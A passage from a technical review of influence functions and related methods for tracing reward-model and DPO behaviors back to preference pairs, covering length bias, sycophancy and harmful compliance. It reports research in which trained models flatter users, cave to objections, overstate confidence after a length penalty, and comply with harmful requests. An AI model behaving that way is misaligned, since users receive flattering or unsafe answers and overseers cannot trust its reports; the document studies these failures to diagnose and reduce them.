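In practice, the auxiliary model goes through a full stage of training rather than one step. Zhang and colleagues argue that DPO's implicit penalty keeps the model close to its starting point, although the penalty restrains its outputs more directly than its parameters. On Qwen3-0.6B-Base, LossDiff and the gradient score had a linear correlation of 0.77 and a rank correlation of 0.80. The linear correlation leaves about 40% of the variance unexplained, so LossDiff is tolerable for sorting thousands of pairs but gives weak support for a claim about any one pair.

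The other substitute is the implicit reward margin $m$ itself, which needs no validation set. On the small Llama model, its linear correlation with the gradient score was 0.67 and its rank correlation was 0.66. Computing both substitutes for the 5,000 pairs took 5 minutes instead of 10 hours, not counting the time to train the auxiliary model.

That the margin works at all is odd, since a larger margin means a smaller weight and ought to mean a smaller score. Zhang and colleagues explain that a pair with a large margin tends to push the model the same way as the validation data. A rough calculation makes the argument more definite. To first order, the margin is

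$$m\approx\beta\,(g_w-g_l)\cdot(\theta-\theta_{\text{ref}}),$$

where $\theta-\theta_{\text{ref}}$ is the distance the model has travelled in training so far. It travelled there by following the directions that many training pairs share, and validation pairs from the same dataset share them too. So the margin is itself an estimate of the inner product in the influence score. It is large for pairs that agree with the rest of the data and negative for pairs that contradict it.

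If agreement with the validation data were exactly proportional to the margin $m$, the score would vary as $m\,(1-\sigma(m))$. This function rises from −1.76 at a margin of −2, through 0 at 0, to a peak of 0.28 at about 1.28. Beyond the peak, the weight $1-\sigma(m)$ falls proportionally faster than agreement rises, and the function drops to 0.07 at a margin of 4. Over the range where most pairs lie early in training, agreement rises faster than the weight falls, so a larger margin goes with a higher score.

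The same calculation suggests that the substitute should fail at the very start of training and again late in training. At the start, all margins are 0 and contain no information, so Zhang and colleagues train for a short stage before they measure anything. Late in training, many pairs are past the peak, and repeated passes over the data also let each pair raise its own margin, whether or not it agrees with the validation pairs. By the fifth epoch on the Llama model, the linear correlation between margin and score had dropped to 0.06. LossDiff's correlation fell less, as expected, since LossDiff still depends on the validation data.

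Other researchers replace the gradients with activations, the numbers that a network computes internally while it processes a text. Goodfire averages the activations over each response, subtracts the rejected response's average from the chosen one's, and compares the result with the same difference for the behavior of interest. This calculation has the same form as the influence formula, but without the weight $\omega$. It took 12 H100-hours instead of 128. In *Where Does Olmo Get Its Values?*, Sun, Conmy and Engels used similar dot products to predict, before training, how DPO would change the values expressed by the Olmo 3 7B model. The predicted and actual changes had a rank correlation of 0.741. They predicted the effect of the whole dataset, however, and a method can do that accurately while misjudging many individual pairs.

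## How is a reward model's preference for long answers traced to particular preference pairs?

A reward model that favors long answers will train a chatbot to be wordy. In *Loose lips sink ships*, Shen, Zheng and colleagues (2023) scored 4,000 answers with a reward model trained on Anthropic-HH, Anthropic's collection of helpful and harmless dialogues, and found that the reward rose strongly with length. They suspected that annotators tend to prefer longer responses and that the reward model learns this preference as a shortcut. If so, the bias comes from particular preference pairs, and influence scores might identify them. Min and colleagues built their experiments around this idea.

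### The influence score for a reward model

Write $g_w$ and $g_l$ for the gradients of the reward model's scores for the chosen and rejected responses, and $m$ for the margin between those scores. The gradient of the Bradley-Terry loss is then

$$\nabla L_{\text{BT}}=-\omega\,(g_w-g_l),\qquad \omega=1-\sigma(m).$$

This is the DPO gradient without the factor $\beta$, and with the gradient of a score in place of the gradient of a log-probability. Let the target function be the negative loss summed over a validation set, whose pairs carry a prime. The influence function becomes

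$$I(d)=\frac{\omega}{n}\sum_{j}\omega'_j\,\big(g'_{w,j}-g'_{l,j}\big)^\top H^{-1}\,(g_w-g_l).$$

Unlike the gradient dot product that Zhang and colleagues use for DPO, this formula keeps the inverse Hessian, $H^{-1}$. Min and colleagues trained only a LoRA correction to their model, but that correction has 42 million parameters, so $H$ would be a 42-million-by-42-million matrix.

They avoid building it with a method from Kwon, Wu and colleagues (2023), in *DataInf*. Let $v_i$ be the loss gradient of training pair $i$. DataInf first replaces the Hessian with the average of the matrices $v_iv_i^\top$, layer by layer, and adds a damping term $\lambda$. It then inverts each of these simple matrices separately and averages the inverses, instead of averaging first and inverting afterwards:

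$$\Big(\frac1n\sum_i v_iv_i^\top+\lambda\,\mathrm{Id}\Big)^{-1}\approx\frac1n\sum_i\big(v_iv_i^\top+\lambda\,\mathrm{Id}\big)^{-1}=\frac{1}{n\lambda}\sum_i\Big(\mathrm{Id}-\frac{v_iv_i^\top}{\lambda+\|v_i\|^2}\Big).$$

The last step is exact and uses the Sherman-Morrison formula for inverting a matrix of this shape. With $u$ for the gradient of the validation loss, the score of pair $k$ is now

$$I(d_k)\approx\frac{1}{n\lambda}\Big[u\cdot v_k-\frac1n\sum_i\frac{(u\cdot v_i)(v_i\cdot v_k)}{\lambda+\|v_i\|^2}\Big].$$

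The remaining expression contains only dot products. The first term is the gradient dot product, and the second corrects for what pair $k$ has in common with the rest of the training data.

Both replacements introduce errors. The first relies on an identity for negative log-likelihoods such as the Bradley-Terry loss, but the identity holds only on average over labels drawn from the model's predictions. With the actual label, and leaving aside the network's curvature, a pair's contribution is off by a factor of $e^{-m}$, where $m$ is its margin. The estimated Hessian therefore gives too much weight to pairs that the model ranks against their label and almost none to those it has fitted with confidence. A pair with a margin of −2 counts 7.4 times too much, and a pair with a margin of 4 counts about 55 times too little.

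The second error shows up in the earlier example with three rated responses, where the gradient dot product missed response B's indirect effect. We set $\lambda$ to a tenth of the average squared gradient entry, as Kwon and colleagues do, and rescale the scores so that A has −1. The damped influence function then gives B +0.45 and C +0.55. DataInf gives them +0.31 and +0.69, and the gradient dot product gives them 0 and +1. DataInf recovers the sign of B's effect and about two thirds of its relative size.

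On real networks, DataInf's accuracy also falls between the two. Kwon and colleagues fine-tuned a small language model with LoRA so that they could still compute the damped influence function exactly. They trained it on classification tasks with 20% of the labels flipped. On one task, with a LoRA correction of rank 1, DataInf had a correlation of 0.64 with the exact scores, against 0.50 for the gradient dot product. The correlation generally fell as the rank rose to 4. Min and colleagues used rank 16 on a model with 8 billion parameters, which is too large for the exact calculation, so the accuracy of their scores as influence estimates is unknown. They instead judge the scores by how well those scores detect biased labels.

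### Compressing the gradients

DataInf uses the dot products of each training gradient with the validation gradient and with other training gradients. One gradient takes 160 MB, and 100,000 of them would fill 15.6 TB, so the original method recomputes the gradients instead of storing them. This requires at least two passes through the data.

Min and colleagues shrink each gradient from 42 million numbers to about 65,000 (256 KB) with a technique from Li and Li (2023), in *OPORP*. It shuffles the entries of the vector, multiplies each by a random sign, cuts the result into equal bins and adds up the entries in each bin. Every vector gets the same shuffle and the same signs. If $a$ and $b$ are two gradients, $s_i=\pm1$ the signs, and $x$ and $y$ the compressed vectors, then

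$$x\cdot y=\sum_i a_ib_i+\sum_{\substack{i\neq i'\\ \text{same bin}}}s_is_{i'}\,a_ib_{i'}.$$

The first sum is the dot product we want. In the second, each product $s_is_{i'}$ is as likely to be −1 as +1, so the sum is zero on average. By Li and Li's variance formula, the typical error for two nearly perpendicular gradients is about 0.4% of the product of their lengths. This is small, but the true dot product for two unrelated pairs may well be even closer to zero.

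The compressed gradients of 100,000 pairs fit into 24.4 GB. Computing and compressing them took 11.1 hours, and calculating influence scores for 1,000 validation pairs then took 92 seconds, compared with 28.8 hours for DataInf without compression. For sycophancy, the compressed and uncompressed scores correlated at 0.93 and detected biased labels equally well. I suspect that reuse matters more in practice than the 2.5-times speed-up, since scoring the same pairs against a new validation set needs only the new set's gradients and a minute or two of arithmetic.

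### A validation set of short answers

The study's method depends on the choice of target, the held-out pairs on which influence is measured. Min and colleagues took 6,121 held-out pairs from the helpful part of Anthropic-HH and kept the 2,629 in which the chosen response has fewer tokens than the rejected one, which they call the Concise set. In each of these pairs, people judged the shorter response more helpful. A training pair that teaches the reward model to prefer longer responses therefore raises the loss on the Concise set and gets a negative score. For sycophancy, the tendency to flatter users or agree with them, they used 171 pairs in which the chosen response was the less sycophantic one.

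Length is the only criterion for selecting the Concise set. Whether the set reflects helpfulness depends on the judgments of the original annotators, the same kind of people whose labels are in question.

Min and colleagues planted biased labels among 15,000 training pairs so that they would know which pairs to look for. For length, they took a fifth of the pairs and swapped the labels wherever the chosen response was shorter, which altered 984 pairs (6.56% of the training set). For sycophancy, they had GPT-4o and Gemini-1.5-Pro rate each response from 1 to 5, then swapped the labels where the chosen response was less sycophantic by under 1.5 points, which altered 4.17% of the training set. They then trained Llama-3-8B as a reward model on each dataset for four epochs and ranked all training pairs by influence.

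The table gives the area under the ROC curve (AUC), the probability that a randomly picked altered pair ranks as more suspicious than a randomly picked unaltered one. Random guessing would give an AUC of 0.5.

| Detector | Length bias | Sycophancy bias |
|---|---|---|
| Influence score | 0.800 | 0.711 |
| Self-confidence (the model's probability for the label) | 0.616 | 0.585 |
| Entropy of the model's prediction | 0.589 | 0.533 |
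| Nearest neighbors among validation activations | 0.582 | 0.533 |
| Mahalanobis distance from validation activations | 0.576 | 0.560 |

Min and colleagues also asked GPT-4o and Gemini-1.5-Pro which response in each pair was more helpful. At the same rate of false alarms, influence scores detected more of the planted length bias, by 5.3% over GPT-4o and 25.6% over Gemini-1.5-Pro. Both models date from 2024, so we can infer little from this comparison about how well a current model would do.

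The validation set can be small. Performance stopped improving at about 50 pairs for length and 100 for sycophancy, and *Influence Functions for Preference Dataset Pruning* (2025), which scores comparisons of short summaries, also uses only 100. But the set has to resemble the training data. When Min and colleagues used 145 pairs from HelpSteer2, a dataset with more varied prompts and answers from a newer model, the AUC for length fell to 0.620, hardly better than self-confidence, which needs no validation set.

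### What the detector detects

An AUC of 0.80 is too low to identify particular pairs reliably. A threshold that catches 80% of the altered length labels also flags a third of the unaltered pairs. Because unaltered pairs are far more common, only about one in seven flagged pairs is an altered one. For sycophancy, it is about one in sixteen.

The table also lacks a simple baseline, a rule that flags every pair in which the chosen response is the longer one. This rule needs no model and catches every planted length label, because all of them put the longer response in the chosen position. Annotators chose the longer response in 57% of the validation pairs, and if the training data are similar, the rule has an AUC of about 0.69. The number of labels that Min and colleagues had to swap suggests that the share is higher in training, which would lower the AUC to about 0.64. Both values are higher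 than the AUC of any baseline in the table.

Influence scores still do better than the rule, and the formula suggests why. The sign of a score depends on whether the pair's preference matches the validation set's, here mostly on length. Its size grows with the weight $\omega$, which is large when the reward model ranks the pair against its label. Ranking by self-confidence is the same as ranking by $\omega$. The most negative scores should therefore go to pairs in which the chosen response is long and the reward model scores it below the rejected one.

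A test with the opposite validation set supports this reading. Min and colleagues repeated the ranking with the Verbose set, the 3,492 validation pairs whose chosen response is longer. The AUC fell from 0.80 to 0.202, close to the 0.20 that an exact reversal of the ranking would give. Both sets contain answers that people preferred, so if agreement about quality had driven the ranking, much of the ranking would have stayed the same when the validation set changed.

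The published figures suggest that the reward model never came to prefer long answers, even after training on the altered labels. It ranked 49.9% of the Concise pairs and 44.9% of the Verbose pairs correctly, which means it favored the longer response in only 47% of the validation pairs. The altered labels had raised that share from 42%. With either set of labels, the model agreed with the human labels slightly less than half the time, whereas the public reward model that Li, Krishna and Lakkaraju used reached 69% on held-out comparisons. Unless the published table contains an error, the experiment traces a shift of about five percentage points in a reward model that predicts human preferences poorly.

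### The check on unaltered data

Min and colleagues then trained a reward model on the original labels and examined the 100 pairs that most harmed its performance on the Concise set. Four people, including two of the study's authors, judged which response in each pair was more helpful without seeing the labels. They disagreed with the original label on 47 of these pairs, compared with 13 of 100 random pairs. For sycophancy, the counts were 55 and 33.

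Some of the errors are obvious. For example, one user asked whom to call when locked out of a car. The chosen response recommends an app for getting a jump-start, and the rejected one suggests calling the manufacturer's roadside assistance number.

This is good evidence that the scores find bad labels in real data, but weaker evidence about length. The annotators judged helpfulness, not why the original labeller chose as they did, and a careless labeller can pick a long wrong answer without preferring long answers. The random sample also includes pairs whose chosen response is short, so a fairer comparison would have drawn 100 random pairs with a long chosen response. The annotators agreed with the original label on 38 of the top 100 pairs, but a correct label can still train a reward model to favor length if the better answer is longer.

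### Correcting a labeller's strategy

The second experiment uses the scores in bulk and simulates two labellers, an expert called Alice and a non-expert called Bob. Both judge a response by a weighted sum of four ratings from HelpSteer2: correctness, coherence, complexity and verbosity. Alice's weights are 1.04, 0.46, 0.47 and −0.33, so she mildly penalizes verbosity. Bob has five versions with different weights, such as 1.1, 1, 3.1 and 3, and all five reward verbosity. Alice labels only 432 validation pairs, while Bob labels 8,218 training pairs and agrees with her on about 73% of them.

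Min and colleagues train a reward model on Bob's labels and compute each pair's influence on the loss over Alice's labels. They split Bob's pairs at the median influence into a helpful half and a harmful half. They then train a support vector machine, which fits the best straight boundary between two groups, to separate the halves using the four rating differences between the response Bob chose and the one he rejected in each pair. They use the boundary's weights as Bob's new strategy.

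Bob's agreement with Alice rose by 15.8%, and the cosine similarity between their weights rose by 0.45. About 50 of Alice's labels were enough. Using Mahalanobis distance or nearest neighbors instead of influence made Bob worse. But the reward model's accuracy improved by only 2.2%.

The median split classifies half of Bob's pairs as harmful, although he disagrees with Alice on only about a quarter, so it must misclassify many pairs. The method still works because it estimates just four numbers from thousands of noisy scores. The simulation also makes the task easy, since both labellers see identical ratings and combine them linearly. Real experts and novices may also disagree about how correct an answer is.

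### Planted labels and natural bias

Bob's bias is closer to natural length bias than the planted labels are. He gives wordiness too much weight in every judgment but never chooses on length alone, and no small group of pairs is responsible for the bias.

A toy reward model shows what this does to influence scores. Suppose it has one parameter $a$, the extra reward for being the longer response. Among 15,000 pairs, annotators chose the longer response in 8,557 and the shorter in 6,443, the same proportions as in the Anthropic-HH validation data. The best fit is

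$$a=\log\frac{8557}{6443}=0.284.$$

Each of the 8,557 pairs has exactly the same influence on $a$, about +0.00012. Removing any hundred of them lowers $a$ by 4%, and removing the preference altogether would take 2,114 deletions. The preference comes from the data, but because the scores are tied, they don't single out any of these pairs as the main cause. In a real network the scores would differ, because gradients vary in size and some labels are more plausible than others. The highest-ranked pairs would then be those with large gradients rather than those especially responsible for the bias.

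The planted labels are not a small disturbance on this scale either. Adding 984 of them raises $a$ to 0.558, nearly double.

The evidence from actual reward models is mixed. Bharadwaj, Malaviya and colleagues (2025), in *Flattery, Fluff, and Fog*, found signs that the cause is spread across many training pairs. They rewrote responses to exaggerate one of five features, such as length, list formatting or jargon, and compared reward models with human judges. The reward models preferred the wordier version 60.1% of the time. Averaged over the five features, having more of a feature correlated at +0.36 with the models' preferences and −0.12 with people's. In 2,500 of the models' training pairs, the skews toward these features were often modest. For example, when only one response used jargon, annotators had chosen it 54.4% of the time. These are correlations, but they suggest that training can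 turn a slight skew in the data into a marked preference.

Bharadwaj and colleagues also reduced the problem by fine-tuning the reward models on added pairs in which the exaggerated response is the rejected one, without identifying which existing pairs had caused it. The average gap between the models' and people's preference rates fell from 20.5% to 10.0%.

A second result is harder to reconcile with any kind of tracing. Li, Cheng and colleagues (2025), in *Eliminating Inductive Bias in Reward Models with Information-Theoretic Guidance*, trained a reward model on a dataset whose chosen examples are shorter on average than the rejected ones (623 tokens against 707, prompt included). Its rewards still had a correlation of 0.533 with length on a standard benchmark. A few very long rejected responses could skew the averages and hide a majority of pairs that favor length, and longer answers in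 the benchmark may be better. But the preference might also come from the language model that the reward model was trained from. In that case no preference pair caused it, yet a ranking of pairs by influence would still place some at the top.

In the same study, Li, Cheng and colleagues took about 72,000 clean pairs and added a small number in which a response in bold type, or one laid out as a list, wins for no good reason. The bold pairs made up 0.7% of the training pairs and the list pairs 1.4%. The resulting reward model preferred bold responses 89.0% of the time and lists 92.5%. Without the added pairs, the rates were 49.0% and 52.5%, so a few pairs had caused nearly all of the bias. Removing them also lowered all four reported benchmark scores, by roughly 4 to 8 points.

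So success with planted labels shows that the method can find a concentrated cause when one exists. It doesn't show whether length bias in ordinary data has a concentrated cause, but the toy calculation suggests a way to test this. If removing the top hundred pairs changes the preference for length much more than removing a hundred random pairs with equally long chosen responses, the cause is at least partly concentrated.

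### When the target is itself biased

People often prefer detailed answers for good reasons. *Bias Fitting to Mitigate Length Bias of Reward Model in RLHF* (2025) points out that thorough explanations tend to be longer and that some users ask for long answers, so the right correlation between reward and length may not be zero. The Concise set treats any preference for length as harmful, so relabelling enough of the pairs it flags would produce a reward model that penalizes long answers.

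Several recent reward models are biased against long answers. In *One Bias After Another*, Fein, Lamparth and colleagues (2026) took school mathematics problems and gave each a wrong answer, a correct answer of similar length (about 170 words on average) and a padded version of the correct answer (about 480 words). An unbiased model should prefer the correct answer to the wrong one equally often whether or not it is padded. An older reward model preferred the correct answer more often when it was padded. Several newer models, whose developers had curated the data against wordiness, preferred it less often when it was padded, and sometimes chose a short wrong answer over a long correct one. For these models, the Concise set would flag the wrong pairs. Triplets like those of Fein and colleagues would be a safer target, because they vary length while holding correctness fixed.

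Even a well-chosen target for length may miss changes in other behavior. In *Reward Bias Substitution*, Lamparth, Fein and colleagues (2026) trained a small chatbot with GRPO and subtracted up to 8 points of reward for every 100 tokens. Average length fell from 204 to 170 tokens, but the chatbot's expressed confidence rose from 0.80 to 0.84 while its accuracy on open-ended trivia questions fell from 0.56 to 0.41. Training without the penalty changed neither confidence nor accuracy, so the penalty caused both shifts. This is probably because hedging takes words and reward models tend to score confident answers higher, so a chatbot penalized for length drops its caveats first.

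A length penalty is cruder than relabelling selected pairs, and nobody has shown that relabelling has the same side effect, but it could. Lamparth and colleagues studied 14,375 answers from eight language models to people whom other users had judged to be in the wrong. The answers that endorsed the person's conduct were about 125 characters shorter than those that didn't. If the same link holds in the training pairs, a target that rewards brevity may score some flattering pairs as helpful.

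Compressed gradients let developers check for this with little compute, by scoring the same pairs against separate validation sets for length, confidence and sycophancy. These scores are all computed on fixed texts, whereas reinforcement learning optimizes the chatbot's own answers. Lamparth and colleagues prove that no measurement of rewards and response features on a fixed evaluation set can always distinguish removing a bias from shifting it to another feature, even if the true reward is known. Their proof does not cover gradients, but influence scores on fixed pairs have the same limitation. To find out whether the bias has shifted, and to which feature, developers have to train a chatbot on the corrected reward and measure several features of its answers.

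## Does removing or relabelling the highest-scored pairs change the trained model?

Researchers test influence scores by changing the training data and retraining the model. A single pair has too small an effect to measure, so they remove or relabel a group of pairs from the top or bottom of the ranking. They compare the result with a model trained after the same change to a random group of equal size, because a smaller dataset changes the model whichever pairs are removed.

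Such a test can succeed even if the scores for some individual pairs are wrong. But each score estimates the effect of slightly changing one pair's weight, which may not predict the effect of removing 30,000 pairs.

### Pruning a reward model's data

In *Influence Functions for Preference Dataset Pruning*, Fein and Aranguiz-Dias trained a reward model on about 8,500 pairs of short summaries from TL;DR, a public dataset in which people picked the better summary in each pair. To save computation, they left out the original posts, so the reward model could not compare summaries with them for accuracy. The base model was Llama-3.2-1B, with a LoRA correction of about 1.2 million parameters.

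That is small enough to use the Hessian without DataInf's shortcuts. For each of 100 validation pairs $d'$, they solved

$$(H+\lambda\,\mathrm{Id})\,x=\nabla L(d')$$

with the conjugate gradient method, which improves a guess for $x$ step by step and needs only products of $H$ with a vector, never the matrix itself. A training pair's score is the dot product of $x$ with the pair's own gradient. They compared this with random removal and with the gradient dot product, which they call gradient similarity.

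Removing the lowest-scored 10% of pairs and retraining raised test accuracy by 1.5%, the largest gain at any level of pruning. The gain over training on all the data was not statistically significant. With 1,000 test pairs, an accuracy near 60% has a margin of error of about 3 points either way. Pruning by influence did better at the 10% level than pruning by gradient similarity or at random, and those two methods did about equally well.

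Removing the pairs rated most helpful had a much larger effect. Accuracy dropped to chance without the 30% of pairs that gradient similarity rated most helpful, but only to about 56% without the 30% that the influence function rated most helpful, so gradient similarity, the simpler score, was better at finding helpful pairs. However, a ranking doesn't have to be very precise to cause a drop to chance. If 62 of every 100 pairs agree with the majority taste and 38 contradict it, removing 30 of the agreeing pairs leaves 32 that agree and 38 that contradict.

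Fein and Aranguiz-Dias suggest that curvature matters mostly around harmful pairs. They argue that near helpful pairs the loss surface is fairly flat and the inverse Hessian is close to the identity matrix, so both scores should work. This would mean the two scores agree about the helpful pairs and disagree about the harmful ones, but in their results the scores agreed strongly about the worst pairs and barely more than chance would produce about the best. Solver error is another possible explanation. Conjugate gradient assumes that $H$ stays fixed, but their procedure estimated it from a fresh sample of 20 training pairs at every step.

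### The middle third

Zhang and colleagues ran a similar test on DPO and found that the highest-scored pairs were not the best to train on. They trained Qwen3-0.6B-Base and Llama-3.2-1B for five epochs on 5,000 pairs from UltraFeedback, a public preference dataset. After each epoch, they computed the gradient dot product of each training pair with 3,000 validation pairs, split the training pairs into thirds by score, and continued DPO separately on each third. They tracked the results on 300 test pairs.

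When the model was trained on the lowest-scored third of the pairs, the test loss rose and the average margin on the test pairs fell below zero. With the middle third, the loss fell steadily and the margin grew. With the highest-scored third, the loss fell at first and later rose, while the average margin kept growing.

The average margin and the average loss can rise together, even though a larger margin means a lower loss on any single pair. Suppose ten test pairs all have a margin of 1, so each has a loss of 0.31. If further training moves two of them to 10 and the other eight to −0.5, the average margin rises to 1.6 and the average loss rises to 0.78. The two large margins lower the average loss only slightly, because the loss on those pairs was already small. Zhang and colleagues conclude that the highest-scored pairs make the model overfit to a narrow set of preferences.

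They blame the subjective validation labels, because the highest-scored pairs may just match the quirks of those labels. That may be true in general, but GPT-4 rated the responses in UltraFeedback, so any quirks there are mostly those of one model. Part of the reason may be simpler: a gradient score predicts the effect of a small step, so it may have been accurate for the first few steps, when the highest-scored third did lower the test loss, but not for the many that followed.

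For larger models, Zhang and colleagues replaced the gradient score with their two substitutes that need less compute, LossDiff and the implicit reward margin, and kept only the pairs in the middle range of both. This left 52–64% of the data, depending on the model. The table shows how often the DPO-trained model beat the same model before DPO on AlpacaEval, a set of open-ended prompts, as judged by another language model.

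| Training data | Llama-3.1-8B | Qwen3-8B-Base |
|---|---|---|
| All pairs | 78.4% | 63.9% |
| Random 64% | 75.9% | 64.1% |
| 64% chosen by GPT-4 scores | 81.1% | 63.8% |
| 64% chosen by a reward model | 83.8% | 69.4% |
| 64% from the middle of both substitutes | 87.1% | 71.5% |

Training Llama on only the discarded pairs gave 61.2%, though there were also fewer of them. The substitute scores seem to work almost as well as the gradient scores. On Pythia-410M, which is small enough for the gradient scores themselves to be computed, training on the pairs in the middle range of those scores gave 86.2% on AlpacaEval. Training on the pairs selected by the substitutes gave 85.2%, compared with 76.6% for a random selection of the same size as the substitutes' set.

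These large gains over random selection support the rule for choosing data, but not the ranking behind it. If a higher score reliably meant a more helpful pair, discarding the top of the ranking should have made the model worse. The result does not flatly contradict the TL;DR experiment, because that experiment removed only the helpful end and left the harmful pairs in place, while this rule removes both ends.

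### Probes and gradients

Both experiments aimed at general quality. Goodfire's researchers Xiao and Aranguri targeted one behavior, OLMo 2 7B's compliance with harmful requests that carry a formatting instruction. Their main method is the activation score mentioned earlier. Let $\bar a(y)$ be the average activation at the model's 20th layer over the tokens of a response $y$, computed with the model as it was before DPO. Over the same 150 prompts as in the gradient scores' validation pairs, they averaged the difference between the model's answers after and before DPO. They then compared the result with each training pair:

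$$v=\frac{1}{150}\sum_{i=1}^{150}\Big[\bar a\big(y_i^{\text{after}}\big)-\bar a\big(y_i^{\text{before}}\big)\Big],\qquad s(d)=\cos\big(v,\ \bar a(y_w)-\bar a(y_l)\big).$$

The vector $v$ is the probe, and pairs with a high $s$ rank as the most responsible for the behavior. The probe was added to the earlier model's activations during generation to check that it captured the behavior. The model then complied with many more harmful requests that carried a formatting instruction, but hardly any more of those without one. In the five top-ranked pairs, the chosen response complied with an explicit or insulting request and the rejected response refused.

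*Concept Influence* relates such probes to influence functions. A rough version of the argument starts from the chain rule. If $J$ is the matrix of derivatives of the activations $a$ with respect to the parameters, an example's gradient is $\nabla_\theta L=J^\top\nabla_aL$. Take as the target function the strength of the direction $v$ in the activations on a test prompt, whose own derivative matrix is $J_*$. The gradient dot product, with positive meaning raised, is then

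$$-\,v^\top J_*J^\top\,\nabla_aL.$$

Replacing $J_*J^\top$ with the identity matrix leaves $-v\cdot\nabla_aL$, which measures how strongly the example pulls the activations along $v$. A probe also replaces $-\nabla_aL$ with the activations. For a preference pair, this assumes that training moves the model towards the activations of the chosen response and away from those of the rejected one. In removal tests on models that training had made malicious, *Concept Influence* found that such approximations were more than ten times as fast as influence functions and performed comparably in many settings.

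In the OLMo 2 experiment, removing or relabelling the probe's highest-ranked pairs reduced harmful responses more than doing the same with pairs ranked by gradient scores or by GPT-5-mini. The gradient scores take far more compute than the probe, and GPT-5-mini ranked pairs by how much more toxic the chosen response was than the rejected one. The researchers repeated DPO on the edited data and measured harmful responses on 120 prompts from real conversations, with 100 responses to each. The reductions given earlier, 63% from removing pairs and 78% from swapping their labels, came from editing the probe's top 30,000 pairs, or 8% of the data.

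The gradient baseline, the version of LESS described earlier, had some handicaps. To obtain the gradients, Goodfire trained a LoRA correction on a random 5% of the data for four epochs, so the scores describe a stand-in model, not the DPO run that produced the behavior. LESS also omits the inverse Hessian, and this version compressed each gradient to 8,192 numbers. When the fewest pairs were removed, the gradient scores and the judge both did better than the probe. The gradient scores may therefore have identified the pairs most responsible for the behavior well enough, but lost accuracy further down the list.

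A ranking for relabelling should leave out the training weight $\omega$. The probe leaves it out, which may explain part of its advantage in the swap test. Swapping also slightly lowered the model's score on school mathematics problems.

Twenty language models had written the responses, and dropping every pair that involved the four ranked worst reduced the harmful behavior even more, by 84%. This approach is much less selective, and would remove about 37% of the pairs if all 20 models had contributed equally. Each ranking method also produced a different set of four models, so the rankings agree less about the cause than the similar drops in harmful behavior suggest.

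The methods rank in a similar order in a test where the cause of the model's behaviour is known, though this test used supervised fine-tuning, in which the model imitates single responses. Rosser and Lee, in *Data filtering works a lot worse than you would expect*, mixed 6,000 ordinary conversations with 6,000 examples of reckless financial advice. Training on such advice can make a model give harmful answers to unrelated questions. For each of several rankings of the examples, they then removed 6,000 examples according to that ranking and retrained the model.

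| Ranking | Share of the bad examples removed | Harmful answers after retraining |
|---|---|---|
| No removal | 0% | 18.7% |
| Random | 50.3% | 13.9% |
| Influence function (EK-FAC) | 70.8% | 12.2% |
| Activation difference | 67.6% | 6.1% |
| Probe | 76.4% | 2.7% |
| Language model as judge | 97.3% | 0.0% |

EK-FAC approximates each layer's part of the Hessian as a product of two small matrices, one built from the layer's inputs and one from the gradients at its outputs. In this experiment, it removed more of the bad examples than the activation method did, yet the model retrained after EK-FAC filtering gave twice as many harmful answers. Perhaps the bad examples it missed had more effect on the model, or the two retrained models differed by chance. Judging the examples by their text worked best, but bad financial advice is easy to recognize, so this result may not hold for less obvious bad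 examples.

### Sycophancy without sycophantic pairs

The same kind of probe failed on a different behavior. In *Sycophantic Agreement Transfers with Neutral Data via Contrastive Preference Optimization*, Blank, Ying and colleagues (2026) studied how often a model abandons a correct answer when the user objects. They asked 1,000 multiple-choice questions that every model in the study could answer and followed each with 11 objections, such as "Are you sure?" OLMo 3 7B gave in 12% of the time before DPO and 32% afterwards.

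They found no obvious cause in the roughly 260,000 preference pairs. Only 4% of the pairs contain more than one exchange, and the user corrects a fact in just 11 pairs. A language model rated how far each response endorsed the user's view, and its ratings were almost the same for chosen and rejected responses.

They then built a probe using Goodfire's method, removed up to 60,000 of the top-ranked pairs, and retrained. Sycophancy hardly changed. They also tried logit-linear selection, which scores a pair by how much an instruction to yield to social pressure raises the log-probability of the chosen response relative to the rejected one. With OLMo 3's own training settings, training on the 25,000 highest-scored pairs produced no more sycophancy than training on 25,000 random ones. With harsher settings, the difference was under 3 points.

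Yet the data did cause the sycophancy. In about half of the pairs, Qwen3-32B, which gives in to objections 13.6% of the time, wrote the chosen response, and Qwen3-0.6B, which gives in 0.6% of the time, wrote the rejected one. DPO on these pairs alone produced a sycophancy rate of 38%, and DPO on the same pairs with every label swapped produced 0.6%. The swap also lowered the model's accuracy on the full set of questions from 58% to 39%, largely because many answers became unreadable. Across 15 pairings of models used to write the responses, the logarithm of the ratio between the two models' sycophancy rates explained 76% of the variance in the trained model's rate.

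Blank and colleagues conclude that the signal is spread across the whole dataset, with each pair slightly reflecting the difference between its two teachers. *Don't Blame The Preferences* (2026) is consistent with this. It compared training data with a direction for sycophancy in several models' activations and found that, except for OLMo 3, the preference data were not consistently more sycophantic than the supervised fine-tuning data.

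The filtering test is weaker evidence for this conclusion than it looks. When Blank and colleagues trained on random subsets of the pairs from the two Qwen models, the sycophancy rate rose quickly and then levelled off:

| Random pairs used | 0 | 10,000 | 20,000 | 50,000 | 75,000 | 100,000 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Sycophancy rate | 12.5% | 14.3% | 17.9% | 27.3% | 31.1% | 33.0% |

There are about 125,000 such pairs. If they were interchangeable and a filter used all 60,000 removals on them, the remaining 65,000 would still give a rate of about 30%, before counting the other half of the dataset. A filter could only show a clear effect here if a small fraction of the pairs accounted for most of the rate and the filter found them. The curve can't show whether such a fraction exists, because a random subset twice as large also contains about twice as many of any such pairs.

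Comparing two sets of 25,000 pairs is more informative, because the curve is still steep there. If the selected pairs were twice as potent as random ones, they should have had the same effect as 50,000 random pairs and raised the rate by roughly 8 points. They didn't, although the same method found potent pairs in another preference dataset. The best explanation is therefore that the cause is spread across many pairs, but the evidence depends on two selection methods, neither of which uses parameter gradients.

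The choice of target matters here too. When the objection named a specific wrong answer, the model gave in 97.5% of the time before DPO and 96.7% afterwards, so an attribution study that used only those prompts would have had no increase to explain.

### Deleting, reweighting and rewriting

Deletion may be a poor way to use a good ranking. Luo, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *From Reweighting to Rewriting*, tested this by applying several changes to the same examples. They again used supervised fine-tuning, so the results bear on preference pairs only indirectly. They studied the tendency to decline questions that have no known answer or rest on a false premise, using EK-FAC to score 64,000 training examples for four models. They then took the 1,600 highest-scored and the 1,600 lowest-scored examples (2.5% each) and retrained after deleting each group, doubling its weight, or replacing its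 responses.

Deleting and doubling examples gave unstable results, often no better than making the same change to random examples and sometimes in the wrong direction. Using other weights, or using 800 or 3,200 examples, did not produce a consistent pattern.

Replacing the responses in the highest-scored pairs changed the trained model. Luo and colleagues kept each prompt and replaced its response with a short statement that the question can't be answered. The table shows the share of unanswerable questions that the retrained models declined to answer.

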